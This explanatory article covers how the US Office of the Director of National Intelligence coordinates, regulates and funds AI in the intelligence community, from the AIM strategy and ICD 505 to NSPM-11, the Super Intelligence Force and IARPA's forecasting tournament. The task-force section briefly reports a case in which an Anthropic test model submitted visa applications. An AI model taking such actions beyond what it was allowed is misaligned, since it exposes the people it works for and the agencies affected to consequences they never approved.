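# The Office of the Director of National Intelligence and AI in the US Intelligence Community

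## What the office is and how it coordinates AI adoption

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates US intelligence agencies. Its head, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), is the President's principal adviser on intelligence and leads the intelligence community (IC), a group of 18 agencies and offices that officials call IC elements. The elements include ODNI itself and the CIA, which is an independent agency. Nine others belong to the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. The remaining seven, including the FBI's intelligence arm, belong to civilian departments.

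ODNI does little spying of its own. It coordinates how the intelligence community's elements adopt AI, writes rules for its use, pays outside teams for research through the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), and publishes assessments of foreign AI. These roles depend on an unusual legal position that dates from the office's founding.

Congress created ODNI in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 had found that several agencies held pieces of the plot and that nobody put them together. It thought this was partly because one official ran the CIA, managed the whole intelligence community and advised the President, and no recent holder of the post had done all three jobs well. That official also had little control over the other agencies' budgets. Congress therefore left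 the CIA to its own director and created a Director of National Intelligence to manage the community and advise the President.

### What the Director controls

The DNI's strongest influence over the elements comes from the budget. Each year the DNI gives them budget guidance and puts together the National Intelligence Program, which pays for most of their work apart from purely military intelligence. Moving money later is harder because the 2004 act requires a department head's agreement before the DNI can take $150 million or more, or 5 percent or more of the department's share of the program, from that department in one year.

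The DNI also sets common standards through Intelligence Community Directives, including ICD 505 on AI, from January 2025. The DNI can also set up services for every element to use, such as the IC Information Technology Enterprise, a joint cloud and software environment.

The agencies and the departments above them run operations and handle most hiring and technology purchases. The 2004 act protects department heads' legal responsibilities from encroachment by the DNI, a protection that the Pentagon's allies in Congress fought for. The June 2026 presidential memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, also keeps commanders, directors and agency heads accountable for meeting its obligations, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

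A dispute over In-Q-Tel shows this limit. In-Q-Tel is a CIA-backed venture capital firm that invests in technology for US spies, from satellites to AI, and has funded companies including Palantir. In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then DNI, was trying to bring the firm under ODNI's management. The CIA and others pushed back, warning that the move could disrupt the firm's independence, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption*. In August, *Inside ODNI’s Push to Modernize IC Technology* (Host, 2026) described a finalized ODNI strategy for taking over oversight of the firm. Supporters argue that In-Q-Tel would then buy for the whole community rather than mainly for the CIA, while opponents think the present arrangement serves national security best. Both articles rely on reporting by Politico, and both describe a planned transfer, not a completed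 one. The DNI was responsible for coordinating the community's technology but did not control its best-known technology investor, and apparently could not just order the CIA to give it up.

### The AIM strategy

ODNI's first community-wide plan for AI was Augmenting Intelligence using Machines (AIM), which it released on January 16, 2019 (C4ISRNET, *How the intel community could use machines and AI*, 2019). Sue Gordon, the principal deputy DNI and the office's second in command, championed it.

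The argument of ODNI's *The AIM Initiative* starts from volume. Agencies were collecting data far faster than they could hire people to look at it. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had estimated that, at the pace of the time, processing all its imagery would take more than 8 million analysts by 2037. Gordon's plan set out four kinds of investment, by urgency:

- Immediately, and without end: shared computing infrastructure and data, plus a better understanding of AI, including how adversaries use it.
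- In the short term: commercial and open-source "narrow" AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task.
- In the medium term: work on gaps in what the agencies could get elsewhere. One was AI assurance, which means knowing when a system will fail or when somebody is fooling it. The other was AI that relates different kinds of material, such as images and intercepted speech.
- In the long term: basic research on "sense-making", so that people and machines work from a shared picture of a situation and have grounds to trust each other.

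The most demanding request was that agencies treat their training data and trained models as assets of the whole community. An agency that could not share its data was to share the model it had trained on that data. Gordon and her colleagues accepted that some secrets need tight handling but did not want "need to know" to serve as an excuse. They also wanted the agencies to stop competing for the same few machine-learning specialists.

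ODNI wrote that it wanted the implementation plan to be the IC's own rather than ODNI's plan for the IC. This wording was tactful, and it also roughly described the law, since ODNI had no way to build these systems inside the agencies itself. The plan soon lost its sponsors when Gordon and Dan Coats, then the DNI, left in August 2019.

### Why shared, labelled data comes first

Data came first on the list because machine learning depends on it. To build software that finds missile launchers in satellite photographs, for example, engineers would show a model thousands of pictures in which people have already marked the launchers, and the model would adjust until its answers matched the marks. The engineers would then test it on marked pictures that were not used in training. Without the marks, the model has nothing to learn from, and the engineers cannot tell how often it is wrong. The training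 pictures also have to resemble the ones the model will be used on. ODNI's example was an image classifier that learns from photographs taken on the ground and may then fail on overhead images.

Sharing data matters because one agency seldom has all the right examples. One may have a photograph while another has the phone call that explains it. Each agency also uses its own formats, labels and access rules, so a model cannot relate the two records until someone makes them compatible. This work has to continue because the world changes and a model trained on last year's data becomes outdated.

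Large language models have eased part of this problem since 2019 because they learn from large amounts of unlabelled text. But a chatbot for analysts can use only records that it can find and that the analyst has permission to see, and someone still has to check its answers against cases where the truth is known. According to MeriTalk, Nancy Morgan told an industry forum when she was the IC's chief data officer that the IC had gathered and produced more data in two years than in all the years before, and that the growing pace made it harder to share and safeguard data.

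### What later strategies asked for

Six days after AIM was released, Coats issued the 2019 National Intelligence Strategy, a statement of priorities that DNIs renew about every four years. In it he counted AI among the technologies that would also strengthen adversaries, and asked the elements to innovate more and share more information, but the practical instructions were in AIM.

An outside body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), recommended harder targets. Congress had set it up in 2018, with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as chair. In the letter that opens its 2021 final report, NSCAI's leaders wrote that the government was far from "AI-ready" and that the Defense Department and the IC must get there by 2025. The commissioners also wanted the IC to seek to automate many tasks fully by 2030, according to VentureBeat. They proposed that Congress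 require AI risk and impact assessments from agencies, including those in the IC, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021). Defense Daily's *AI Commission Adopts Recommendations To Strengthen Roles Of DoD, Intelligence CTOs* reported that the Commission had earlier backed a chief technology officer for the whole community. That proposal most directly addressed ODNI's weakness, which was that no single person had authority over what the agencies build. None of these recommendations bound an agency until Congress or the President acted on it.

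Avril Haines, DNI from 2021 to January 2025, and her principal deputy Stacey Dixon, a former director of IARPA, emphasized making the agencies' systems work together. Haines's National Intelligence Strategy of August 2023 called for "interoperable and innovative solutions at scale", with common standards and an approach to technology that starts from data. A month earlier, ODNI had published a data strategy for 2023–2025, which succeeded one for 2017–2021. In it, ODNI asked each element to manage data from collection to disposal, make them discoverable and ready for AI, and train its staff to use them. ODNI had already asked for shareable data in AIM four years earlier, and the repeated request suggests that the elements had been slow to provide them. In early 2024, Haines also made her science and technology adviser, John Beieler, the community's chief AI officer.

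In March 2024, ODNI and the CIA issued a 2024–2026 strategy for open-source intelligence, which draws on information that anyone can find or buy. They asked agencies to coordinate their purchases of commercial data to avoid buying the same data twice. They also asked agencies to manage collection jointly, try out new tools such as generative AI, and train specialists.

The CIA's Open Source Enterprise developed the best-documented tool in this field, OSIRIS, which uses a large language model to summarize open-source material and answers questions through a chatbot. The CIA shares it widely across the intelligence community. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Ewbank stresses that OSIRIS helps specialists make sense of the material and does not write finished analysis. Ewbank ran the CIA's digital directorate until early 2024, so she is describing her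 former agency's work, but it is clear that the CIA built the tool and the joint strategy gave other agencies a reason to use it.

### Cuts and modernization under Gabbard

In August 2025 Gabbard announced a reorganization called "ODNI 2.0". She planned to cut the office's staff by more than 40 percent by the end of September and to close or merge several of its centers, which she said would save over $700 million a year. She argued that the office had grown bloated and duplicated the agencies' work. The cuts could help or hinder AI adoption. A smaller office would duplicate less work, but getting 18 elements to agree on data formats and testing is slow and needs people.

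*DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026), a March 26 news release, is ODNI's own account of the first year of technology work, and three of its items concern AI adoption.

One is a shared repository of cybersecurity authorizations. An agency's security staff must review an application before the agency may run it, and until now a second agency that wanted the same application often repeated the review. The repository lets the second agency rely on the first one's review, as CyberScoop's *ODNI tackles AI, threat hunting, app cybersecurity in year-one tech review* explains. This could matter a good deal for AI products, which change every few months and may be out of date by the time a new review ends.

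ODNI also expanded automated threat hunting, in which software searches the community's networks for intruders who have already got past the defenses. It was preparing a policy framework, governance and standards to speed up the use of AI in cybersecurity and other technology. CyberScoop counted AI policy standards among the year's results, but ODNI wrote in its release only that it "is developing" them. The release came more than a year after the Commission's target date for the community to be AI-ready.

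ODNI gave figures for only one result in the release. It said that sharing classified commercial cloud centers with the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) halved costs and will save hundreds of millions of dollars, but it did not show the calculation. It described the gain in threat hunting as dramatic without giving detection times before and after. It also did not state how many applications are in the repository or how often an agency has accepted another's review. Those two numbers would be easy to collect and would show whether agencies are relying on each other's work.

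### The Super Intelligence Force

In autumn 2026 the DNI took on a second job, outside the intelligence community. On September 29 President Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" (SI) the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Statutory documents keep the old wording. Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, but in federal usage the term now covers ordinary AI too. Around the same time, the heads of major AI companies met at the White House and signed a voluntary accord on safety controls.

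On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the DNI, to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton, who had his Senate confirmation hearing in July, once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). The task force has three co-leads: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (The American Bazaar, 2026, *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy*). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

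The President gave Clayton this role, which the 2004 act does not mention. It adds nothing to ODNI's legal powers, and a later President could give it to somebody else without changing ODNI. Chairing the group also gives him no authority over AI companies. Any legal force the group has comes from the powers of its members' own agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive business practices.

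The force adopted its charter on October 15, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the members have 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. They asked the President's science advisers for a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the companies' accord, while Michael builds a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The leaders also warned companies against late notification and weak fixes. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. They discussed no new laws or rules.

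Senators soon began writing to Clayton in both capacities. On October 13, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged him and the White House science office to strengthen federal standards and independent testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They also wanted better funding for a testing center in the Commerce Department. On November 8, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Nothing ties that request to Clayton's force, which appears to have published no findings by early December.

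There is a reasonable case for giving one person both jobs. Many of the incidents that worry the government involve hacking or foreign theft, and the DNI already sees the secret reporting on those and presents the community's Annual Threat Assessment. Running a task force of officials who work for someone else is also much like running the intelligence community. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, found that Clayton had mostly positive reviews in Washington, but he was only two weeks into the job, and the praise was for him rather than for combining the two jobs.

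The case against the DNI leading the task force starts with the fact that Congress created the post because one official had too many jobs. The second job is also a large one. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Clayton as now leading broad domestic technology and economic policy discussions. Companies may hesitate to report their failures to a group under an intelligence chief, whose agencies can handle information about Americans only under special rules. More seriously, the DNI is supposed to tell the President how dangerous foreign AI is whether or not the answer suits the administration's policy, and Clayton now helps make that policy. Congress placed the DNI outside the Executive Office of the President and barred the DNI from heading any other intelligence agency. Neither provision forbids chairing a task force, but the first was meant to keep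 some distance between the adviser and the White House, and the new role reduces it. This conflict exists however competent Clayton is, but passing the task force to another of its leaders would remove it. The task force would lose some access to intelligence, though the DNI could still supply that as a member.

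## How the office sets rules for the use of AI

ODNI cannot run the agencies' AI projects, but it can write rules that all of them have to follow. Congress and the President make rules too, and the DNI's own have to fit under theirs. The layers differ a good deal in force:

| Layer | Who sets it | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Principles of AI Ethics and AI Ethics Framework (2020) | ODNI | Guidance. ICD 505 requires agencies to adhere to it, but most of it consists of questions |
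| 50 U.S.C. 3334m, amended in December 2025 | Congress | Law. Binds the DNI and the head of each element |
| ICD 505 (January 2025) | The DNI | Binds every element, though elements may waive some of its risk practices |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026), which replaced NSM-25 | The President | Binds the DNI and the agencies, within the law |

### The 2020 ethics guidance

ODNI released its ethics guidance in two parts on July 23, 2020. One part, the *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, commits the agencies to respecting the law, being transparent and accountable, staying objective, keeping human judgment in the process, making systems secure, and drawing on outside science. The Principles are general norms for applying existing laws and policies, and do not change them.

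The second part, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), consists mostly of questions for the people who buy, build or use a system. The questions include whether those people could reach the same goal with less risk without AI, and at what point a human has to take part in the decision. They also cover who investigates if somebody thinks the system no longer meets the Framework, and whether the investigator can stop the system.

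The Framework is more realistic about bias than many similar documents. It acknowledges that agencies deliberately bias their models toward foreign targets and away from information about Americans, so it asks staff to look for "undesired" bias, meaning bias that makes the analysis less reliable or harms people.

Ben Huebner, who then ran ODNI's civil liberties office, told reporters that the Framework "isn't a checklist", according to C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020). Teams can therefore use it for very different systems, but a team can answer every question poorly and still have used it. C4ISRNET also noted that it is hard to verify that agencies apply the guidance because there are so many of them, each with its own mission.

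### What Congress requires

Congress has since given the ethics guidance some legal weight. Under 50 U.S.C. 3334m (unofficial copy at congress.wiki), the DNI must set policies on how the agencies acquire and use AI, review them every year, and keep them consistent with the 2020 Principles and Framework "or any successor guidance". The DNI may rewrite the ethics guidance, but cannot adopt an AI policy that contradicts it while it is in effect.

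The law requires the policies to set conditions for monitoring, retraining and retiring models, and to specify which documents auditors should receive and the minimum paperwork vendors must provide. The community's chief AI officer, or another official whom the DNI picks, must set testing standards in proportion to risk, with benchmarks for common tasks such as translation and recognizing objects in images. The policies must also apply as far as possible to publicly available models that agencies host on classified systems. Congress set a deadline of December 22, 2024 for the policies, and Haines signed ICD 505 about four weeks after that date.

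The latest changes are in the intelligence division of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law on December 18, 2025. The main provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025), requires each element to have a chief AI officer, where the law previously called for a "lead". The community's chief information officer has until December 18, 2026 to identify AI systems that other agencies could reuse with little change. Each chief AI officer must then adopt a policy that promotes sharing the code and models behind those systems. The law now requires something close to what ODNI asked for in its 2019 AIM strategy.

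Other requirements in Section 6602 are weaker. The chief information officer must supply contract terms that reduce dependence on any one vendor, but agency heads only have to consider them. Agency heads must track how well their AI performs, including its safety, fairness and lawfulness, but the section does not require them to publish the results or send them to Congress.

The post of community-wide chief AI officer still exists mainly because of ICD 505. The law mentions the post but does not create it. In 2026 the House Intelligence Committee passed a bill that would establish it, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). If the bill became law, a future DNI could no longer abolish the post by amending the directive.

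### One model under ICD 505

Suppose an agency licenses a commercial language model and wants it to sort incoming reports by subject and urgency, and some of the reports contain US person information. The rules for this case come from ICD 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The agency first works out whether the directive applies. The directive exempts a product that the agency is only testing to decide whether to buy it, as long as nobody uses the model in operations. It also exempts AI that anyone can use for free, if the agency gets it on the same terms as the public and follows the law, and if no element has modified it. The risk management rules still cover these free tools. An element inside a larger department also need not apply the directive to a departmental tool that it does not use for intelligence and that does not run on intelligence networks. None of these exemptions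 fits a licensed, adapted model that sorts intelligence reports.

An intelligence agency's chief AI officer oversees each AI model until the agency retires it. The agency's head chooses this officer, who should be a senior official with authority to speak for the agency on AI and an understanding of privacy and bias. The officer also sits on a council under the intelligence community's chief AI officer. The agency needs a process for approving each model for a particular use, so a model approved to sort reports, for example, should not automatically be allowed to rank the people named in them.

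Engineers would adapt the model by training it further on old reports that analysts have already sorted, which is called fine-tuning. They may use only synthetic data or data that the agency obtained and uses lawfully. The main rules for reports about Americans are the Privacy Act, Executive Order 12333 (the basic presidential order on intelligence activities), and the Attorney General's guidelines under that order. If ODNI's AI guidance conflicts with the Attorney General's guidelines, the Attorney General's guidelines take precedence.

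ICD 505 requires the community's chief AI officer to issue separate guidance on training models with US person information and on using AI to analyze it. The directive itself does not settle whether the engineers must remove names before training, which may be the most important privacy question in the case.

The agency also has to carry out an impact assessment, following NSM-25, its companion framework and guidance from ODNI's Civil Liberties and Privacy Officer. The agency must work with its own privacy official to develop safeguards, which must include following the 2020 ethics guidance. A sensible assessment of this model would measure how often it wrongly marks a report about an American as urgent, and examine what then happens to that person.

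If a minimum risk practice would delay the project too long, the agency may waive it without asking ODNI. It must report the waiver, and any renewal, to the community's chief AI officer within three days. That officer makes the waiver available to ODNI's privacy officer. The directive gives neither officer the power to refuse the waiver. The agency must also keep an inventory of its waivers and restricted uses, which the chief AI officer can ask to see.

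Once the chief AI officer has designated a registry, the agency records the model there so that other agencies can see that it exists and where it came from. Especially sensitive models may go into separate registries. If another agency comes to depend on the model, the first agency must give it at least 30 days' notice of any planned change that could seriously disrupt its work. Commercial vendors often replace their models, so agencies could have to give this notice frequently.

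While the model is in use, the agency tests it for unexpected changes in performance and audits it periodically. The agency chooses the intervals, and its own staff do the audits. It must also tell users how to report errors, bias and privacy concerns, and accept anonymous complaints when appropriate.

Anyone who receives data that the model produced or substantially influenced should get a notice, such as a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Analysts must be able to challenge and reject the model's results, and they remain responsible for the conclusions they draw from them. These protections are weaker when a sorting model wrongly ranks a report low than when it wrongly ranks one high, because an analyst may never open the low-ranked report. The agency would have to check a sample of low-ranked reports to catch such mistakes.

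The last problem is secrecy, because language models can sometimes repeat passages from their training data. The agency's chief AI officer must decide whether the model could reasonably reveal or recreate classified material it has been given. If it could, its output normally takes the highest classification and the tightest handling restrictions of any of that material. For example, if engineers trained such a model on 10,000 Secret reports and a dozen Top Secret ones, even its summary of a newspaper article would normally be Top Secret, unless existing classification guidance allowed a lower marking. If the officer decides that the model could not reveal such material, staff classify its output as they would the same work by a person.

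This rule gives engineers a good reason to leave out the dozen Top Secret reports. It also limits the AIM strategy's plan to share models instead of data, because a model that can reveal its training data needs the same protection as the data.

ODNI has amended ICD 505 at least once, to reflect President Trump's orders of January 20, 2025, against diversity programs. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, the version that Haines signed, gave the community's diversity chief a role in checking compliance with non-discrimination law and reducing unintended bias. The amendment removed that role but kept the ban on unlawful discriminatory bias and the duty to look for unintended bias. It also left the references to NSM-25 in place, which became a problem in June 2026.

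### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

President Biden issued NSM-25 on October 24, 2024, with a companion framework on managing AI risk. The framework banned some uses of AI in national security, singled out high-impact uses for closer scrutiny, and required agencies to follow minimum practices, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC is an advocacy group that opposes the change that followed.

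On June 5, 2026, President Trump replaced this system with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which he blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. That summary is fair, but NSPM-11 keeps some limits. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and their systems must be reliable and controllable. These requirements are stated broadly, and the memorandum does not list high-impact uses or the steps an agency must take before deploying a system.

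NSPM-11 is more detailed about vendors. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off, degrade or secretly alter a system on which the government depends. For intelligence systems, the DNI must direct the termination of contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may allow exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to two of the President's advisers within 30 days. By contrast, an agency that waives a privacy safeguard under ICD 505 does not have to tell the White House.

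The President left the detailed rules for later and gave the job mainly to others. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had until September 3, 2026 to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems. They were to keep it close to OMB's rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, and only had to consult the heads of relevant intelligence elements. Under ICD 505, the community's own chief AI officer writes the risk framework. NSPM-11 therefore moves some of the rule-making away from ODNI, although the DNI received several other tasks:

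| Deadline | What NSPM-11 asks of the DNI |
|---|---|
| September 3, 2026 (90 days) | Help White House science and budget officials plan access to computing power, including secure facilities and an AI test range |
| October 3, 2026 (120 days) | Update procurement so that agencies can quickly get the most advanced models from several vendors |
| October 3 | Build partnerships with willing companies to protect their AI, including from rivals who copy a model by training on its answers |
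| October 3 | Start joint exchanges of data and models |
| October 3 | Develop and put in place an AI training curriculum for national security staff |
| October 3 | Write a joint strategy for AI risk management, with baseline security practices |
| October 3 | Submit standard methods for testing and validating AI |
| October 3 | Advise on a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government can call on |
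| None | Give priority to intelligence on foreign AI |

The DNI shares most of these tasks with the Pentagon, the National Security Agency or other departments. It is not publicly clear which tasks the officials completed. They may still have met the deadlines, since some of the work may be classified, and White House officials review both the risk strategy and the testing methods before any publication. The governance policy due in September does not appear to be public either, and the memorandum called for a classified annex by the same date.

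### The gap in the risk rules

The missing governance policy matters because ICD 505 takes its minimum risk practices from two other documents, NSM-25 and its companion framework. It requires the community's risk framework to include the practices and use restrictions in both, and agencies must follow both documents in their impact assessments. NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the companion framework.

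The old practices arguably still bind the agencies. ICD 505 is the DNI's own order and is based partly on statutes. A DNI can adopt the wording of another document, and that wording could remain part of the directive after the President withdraws the original. Any risk framework the chief AI officer has issued would also stand until someone replaced it. But it is odd for a DNI to enforce rules that the President has rescinded, and NSPM-11 requires agency heads to bring their policies into line with it once the new guidance is out. An agency lawyer would therefore have a decent case for dropping one of the practices. The directive's other rules, on the registry, audits, labels and classification, do not depend on NSM-25 and should be unaffected.

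ODNI could end the uncertainty by revising ICD 505, but no revision since June appears to be public. In July 2026, a list of intelligence directives kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) still gave ICD 505 its original date. This is only weak evidence that the directive has not been revised, because the list did not show the diversity amendment either. The AI policy framework that ODNI was drafting in March, according to Defense One, may also resolve the uncertainty.

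The U.S. Intelligence Community's official website has added to the confusion. In early July, a month after the rescission, it still listed the companion framework among its AI documents. By November 21 somebody had changed "AI" to "SI" on the page, in line with the September order on "Super Intelligence", but the framework was still listed under its new name. A listing does not put a rescinded document back into force, and the edit may have been a simple search and replace. But an employee looking for the current rules would find the framework there and have no obvious reason to doubt it.

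### The civil liberties criticism

EPIC mainly objects that NSPM-11 directs agencies to respect rights without explaining how, after removing the framework that did. The administration does not seem to have answered EPIC directly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises responsible use and clear lines of accountability, and NSPM-11 makes agency heads answerable for civil liberties. But agency heads are hard to hold to account without a standard for judging their agencies' conduct, which the promised governance policy could supply.

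EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens". The usual legal category, US persons, includes permanent residents. The memorandum also requires agencies to follow the Constitution and applicable law, so the wording probably takes no protection away from permanent residents. It could still mislead an official who reads the memorandum but not the older rules behind it.

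Another worry is that agencies can waive safeguards for themselves. The government's best answer is that ICD 505 lets an agency waive minimum practices but gives it no stated power to waive the outright restrictions on use, and that ODNI learns of each waiver within days. This is a limited check because ODNI has no veto. Departments can also be more permissive. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, which has its own intelligence elements, let its chief AI officer waive any requirement of its AI policy, even the bans on certain uses. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the provision alarmed experts. The provision does not override ICD 505 for the department's intelligence work.

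Outsiders can see very little of how this works. The registry is for the intelligence community, and the privacy officer's yearly report on AI oversight goes to the DNI. In the 2020 Principles, the agencies promise transparency only within the bounds of security. That limit makes sense because a public list of models and their weaknesses would help foreign spies. But ODNI could publish the number of waivers each year without naming any systems.

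Under ICD 505, the agencies audit their own AI, and the privacy officer who reviews their risk management works for the DNI. Secrecy would matter less if outsiders with clearances did these checks. Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees also oversee the agencies, and the House bill would give the community's inspector general new powers. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls for Congress rather than the executive branch to set the limits on domestic surveillance. The events of 2026 support that position, since the President needed only his own signature to withdraw the previous President's framework.

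Intelligence agencies also buy personal data from companies, including records of people's movements, purchases and online activity, that they would often need a court order to collect themselves. A panel of advisers to the DNI warned about this practice in a report that ODNI declassified in June 2023. The panel found that the data cover nearly everyone and can be very sensitive, and it recommended that agencies catalog what they buy. ODNI responded in May 2024 with a policy framework that requires extra safeguards for the most sensitive purchases.

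AI makes the problem worse because a model can search millions of records that no analyst would have time to read, and can combine harmless-looking ones to identify someone. ICD 505 addresses part of this problem. It names the 2024 framework among the rules that agencies must follow when they train models, and it calls for guidance on AI whose output may contain US person information even if the input did not. The 2024 framework is older than NSM-25, so NSPM-11 probably leaves it in force. But the framework governs how agencies handle data they are allowed to buy, and Congress would have to act to require a warrant for the purchase.

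## How IARPA funds and tests AI research

IARPA, ODNI's research funding arm, dates from 2007 and pays outside teams to try ideas that may well fail. Its best-documented work is on forecasting world events and detecting sabotaged AI models.

### How a program runs

Each IARPA program depends heavily on its program manager, often a scientist from a university, company or government laboratory. The manager comes up with a new approach to an intelligence problem, sets the goals, writes the test criteria and runs the research from start to finish, according to IARPA's *Our Program Managers*. Before awarding any money, IARPA holds a "Proposers' Day", where researchers comment on the idea, and then publishes an open call for bids, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps*.

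IARPA usually picks several teams to compete on the same problem. The work runs in phases with numerical targets, and an independent party tests the results. A team that misses its targets can lose its funding. In an IARPA podcast, *Disbelief to Doubt*, however, Rob Rahmer described research that agencies wanted even though it missed a program's targets, because it beat their existing tools.

Most of the research is unclassified, which lets IARPA recruit people without security clearances. Defense Daily reported that IARPA often poses a public problem that resembles a secret one. The drawback is that someone later has to adapt the solution to the secret problem.

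ODNI oversees this work through IARPA's director, who answers to the DNI and reviews contracts against milestones. IARPA is part of ODNI. Congress also gets reports, but Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said lawmakers were interested in the numbers of contracts, publications and technology transfers, which were not always what IARPA valued most (Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017)).

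IARPA's budget is classified, so outsiders cannot compare what its programs cost with what they achieved. The DNI does disclose the total request for the National Intelligence Program, which includes IARPA's budget. That request was $81.9 billion for fiscal year 2027, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

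### The forecasting tournament

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA ran a forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), which Matheny managed before he became director. Five university teams competed to find the best ways of getting forecasts from many people and combining them. One question was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Most questions had an answer within a year, so IARPA could check the forecasts against events. The organizers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast would fall between 10 and 90 percent, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

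Over four years, thousands of people made more than a million forecasts on about 500 questions. The teams sent their forecasts daily to an independent evaluator. The benchmark was the unweighted average of a control group's forecasts.

The evaluator used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. The outcome that occurs counts as 1 and the other as 0. A person who gives 80 percent to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.5 whatever happens, and 80 percent on an event that does not happen scores 1.28. Lower is better, and the worst possible score is 2. Forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they actually believe, because squaring makes confident mistakes expensive. (Some papers count only one of the two outcomes, which halves every score.)

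The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, won. It recruited volunteers, trained some of them in probabilistic reasoning, had some work in teams, and tracked their accuracy. It put its best performers, whom it called superforecasters, in their own teams.

It then averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records, and pushed the average away from 50 percent. This adjustment makes sense when forecasters know different things. If ten people each say 70 percent for different reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons should be more confident than any of them. One common formula turns an average *p* into *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ). With *a* = 2, an average of 70 percent becomes about 84 percent. The value of *a* has to come from past questions, because too large a value makes the combined forecast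 overconfident. According to a participant's account published by the Society of Actuaries (2015), the project's bias-correction model beat the plain average and several more complicated methods.

After two years the project was about 70 percent more accurate than the benchmark, a bigger improvement than the other four teams managed combined, according to *ACE Forecasting*, a case study on the government's citizen science website. If the benchmark had scored 0.40, for instance, a 70 percent improvement would mean a score of 0.12. The project's best methods also gave the correct outcome a probability above 50 percent in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). That figure is less impressive because it includes forecasts from the last days of a question, when the answer may be fairly obvious.

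The margin over the control group is strong evidence that the methods worked, because the forecasts came before the events and someone else scored them. But four of the five teams struggled to recruit and keep enough forecasters, so part of the project's lead over its rivals may have come from better recruiting and retention. The control group was made up of ordinary forecasters, so beating it does not show that the project would beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

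### Why the agencies did not keep it up

The intelligence community's own forecasting system allowed such a comparison. By 2010, IARPA had set up the IC Prediction Market, a classified market in which intelligence staff traded contracts that paid out if an event happened. A contract's price served as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability.

Seth Goldstein and colleagues later found that the Good Judgment Project's best method was roughly 30 percent more accurate than this market. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, argue that much of the gap came from how the two systems combined forecasts. When the project's volunteers also used a market, they did about as well as the intelligence staff. That is still remarkable for people working from public information, but it falls short of the common claim that superforecasters beat analysts with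 secret information.

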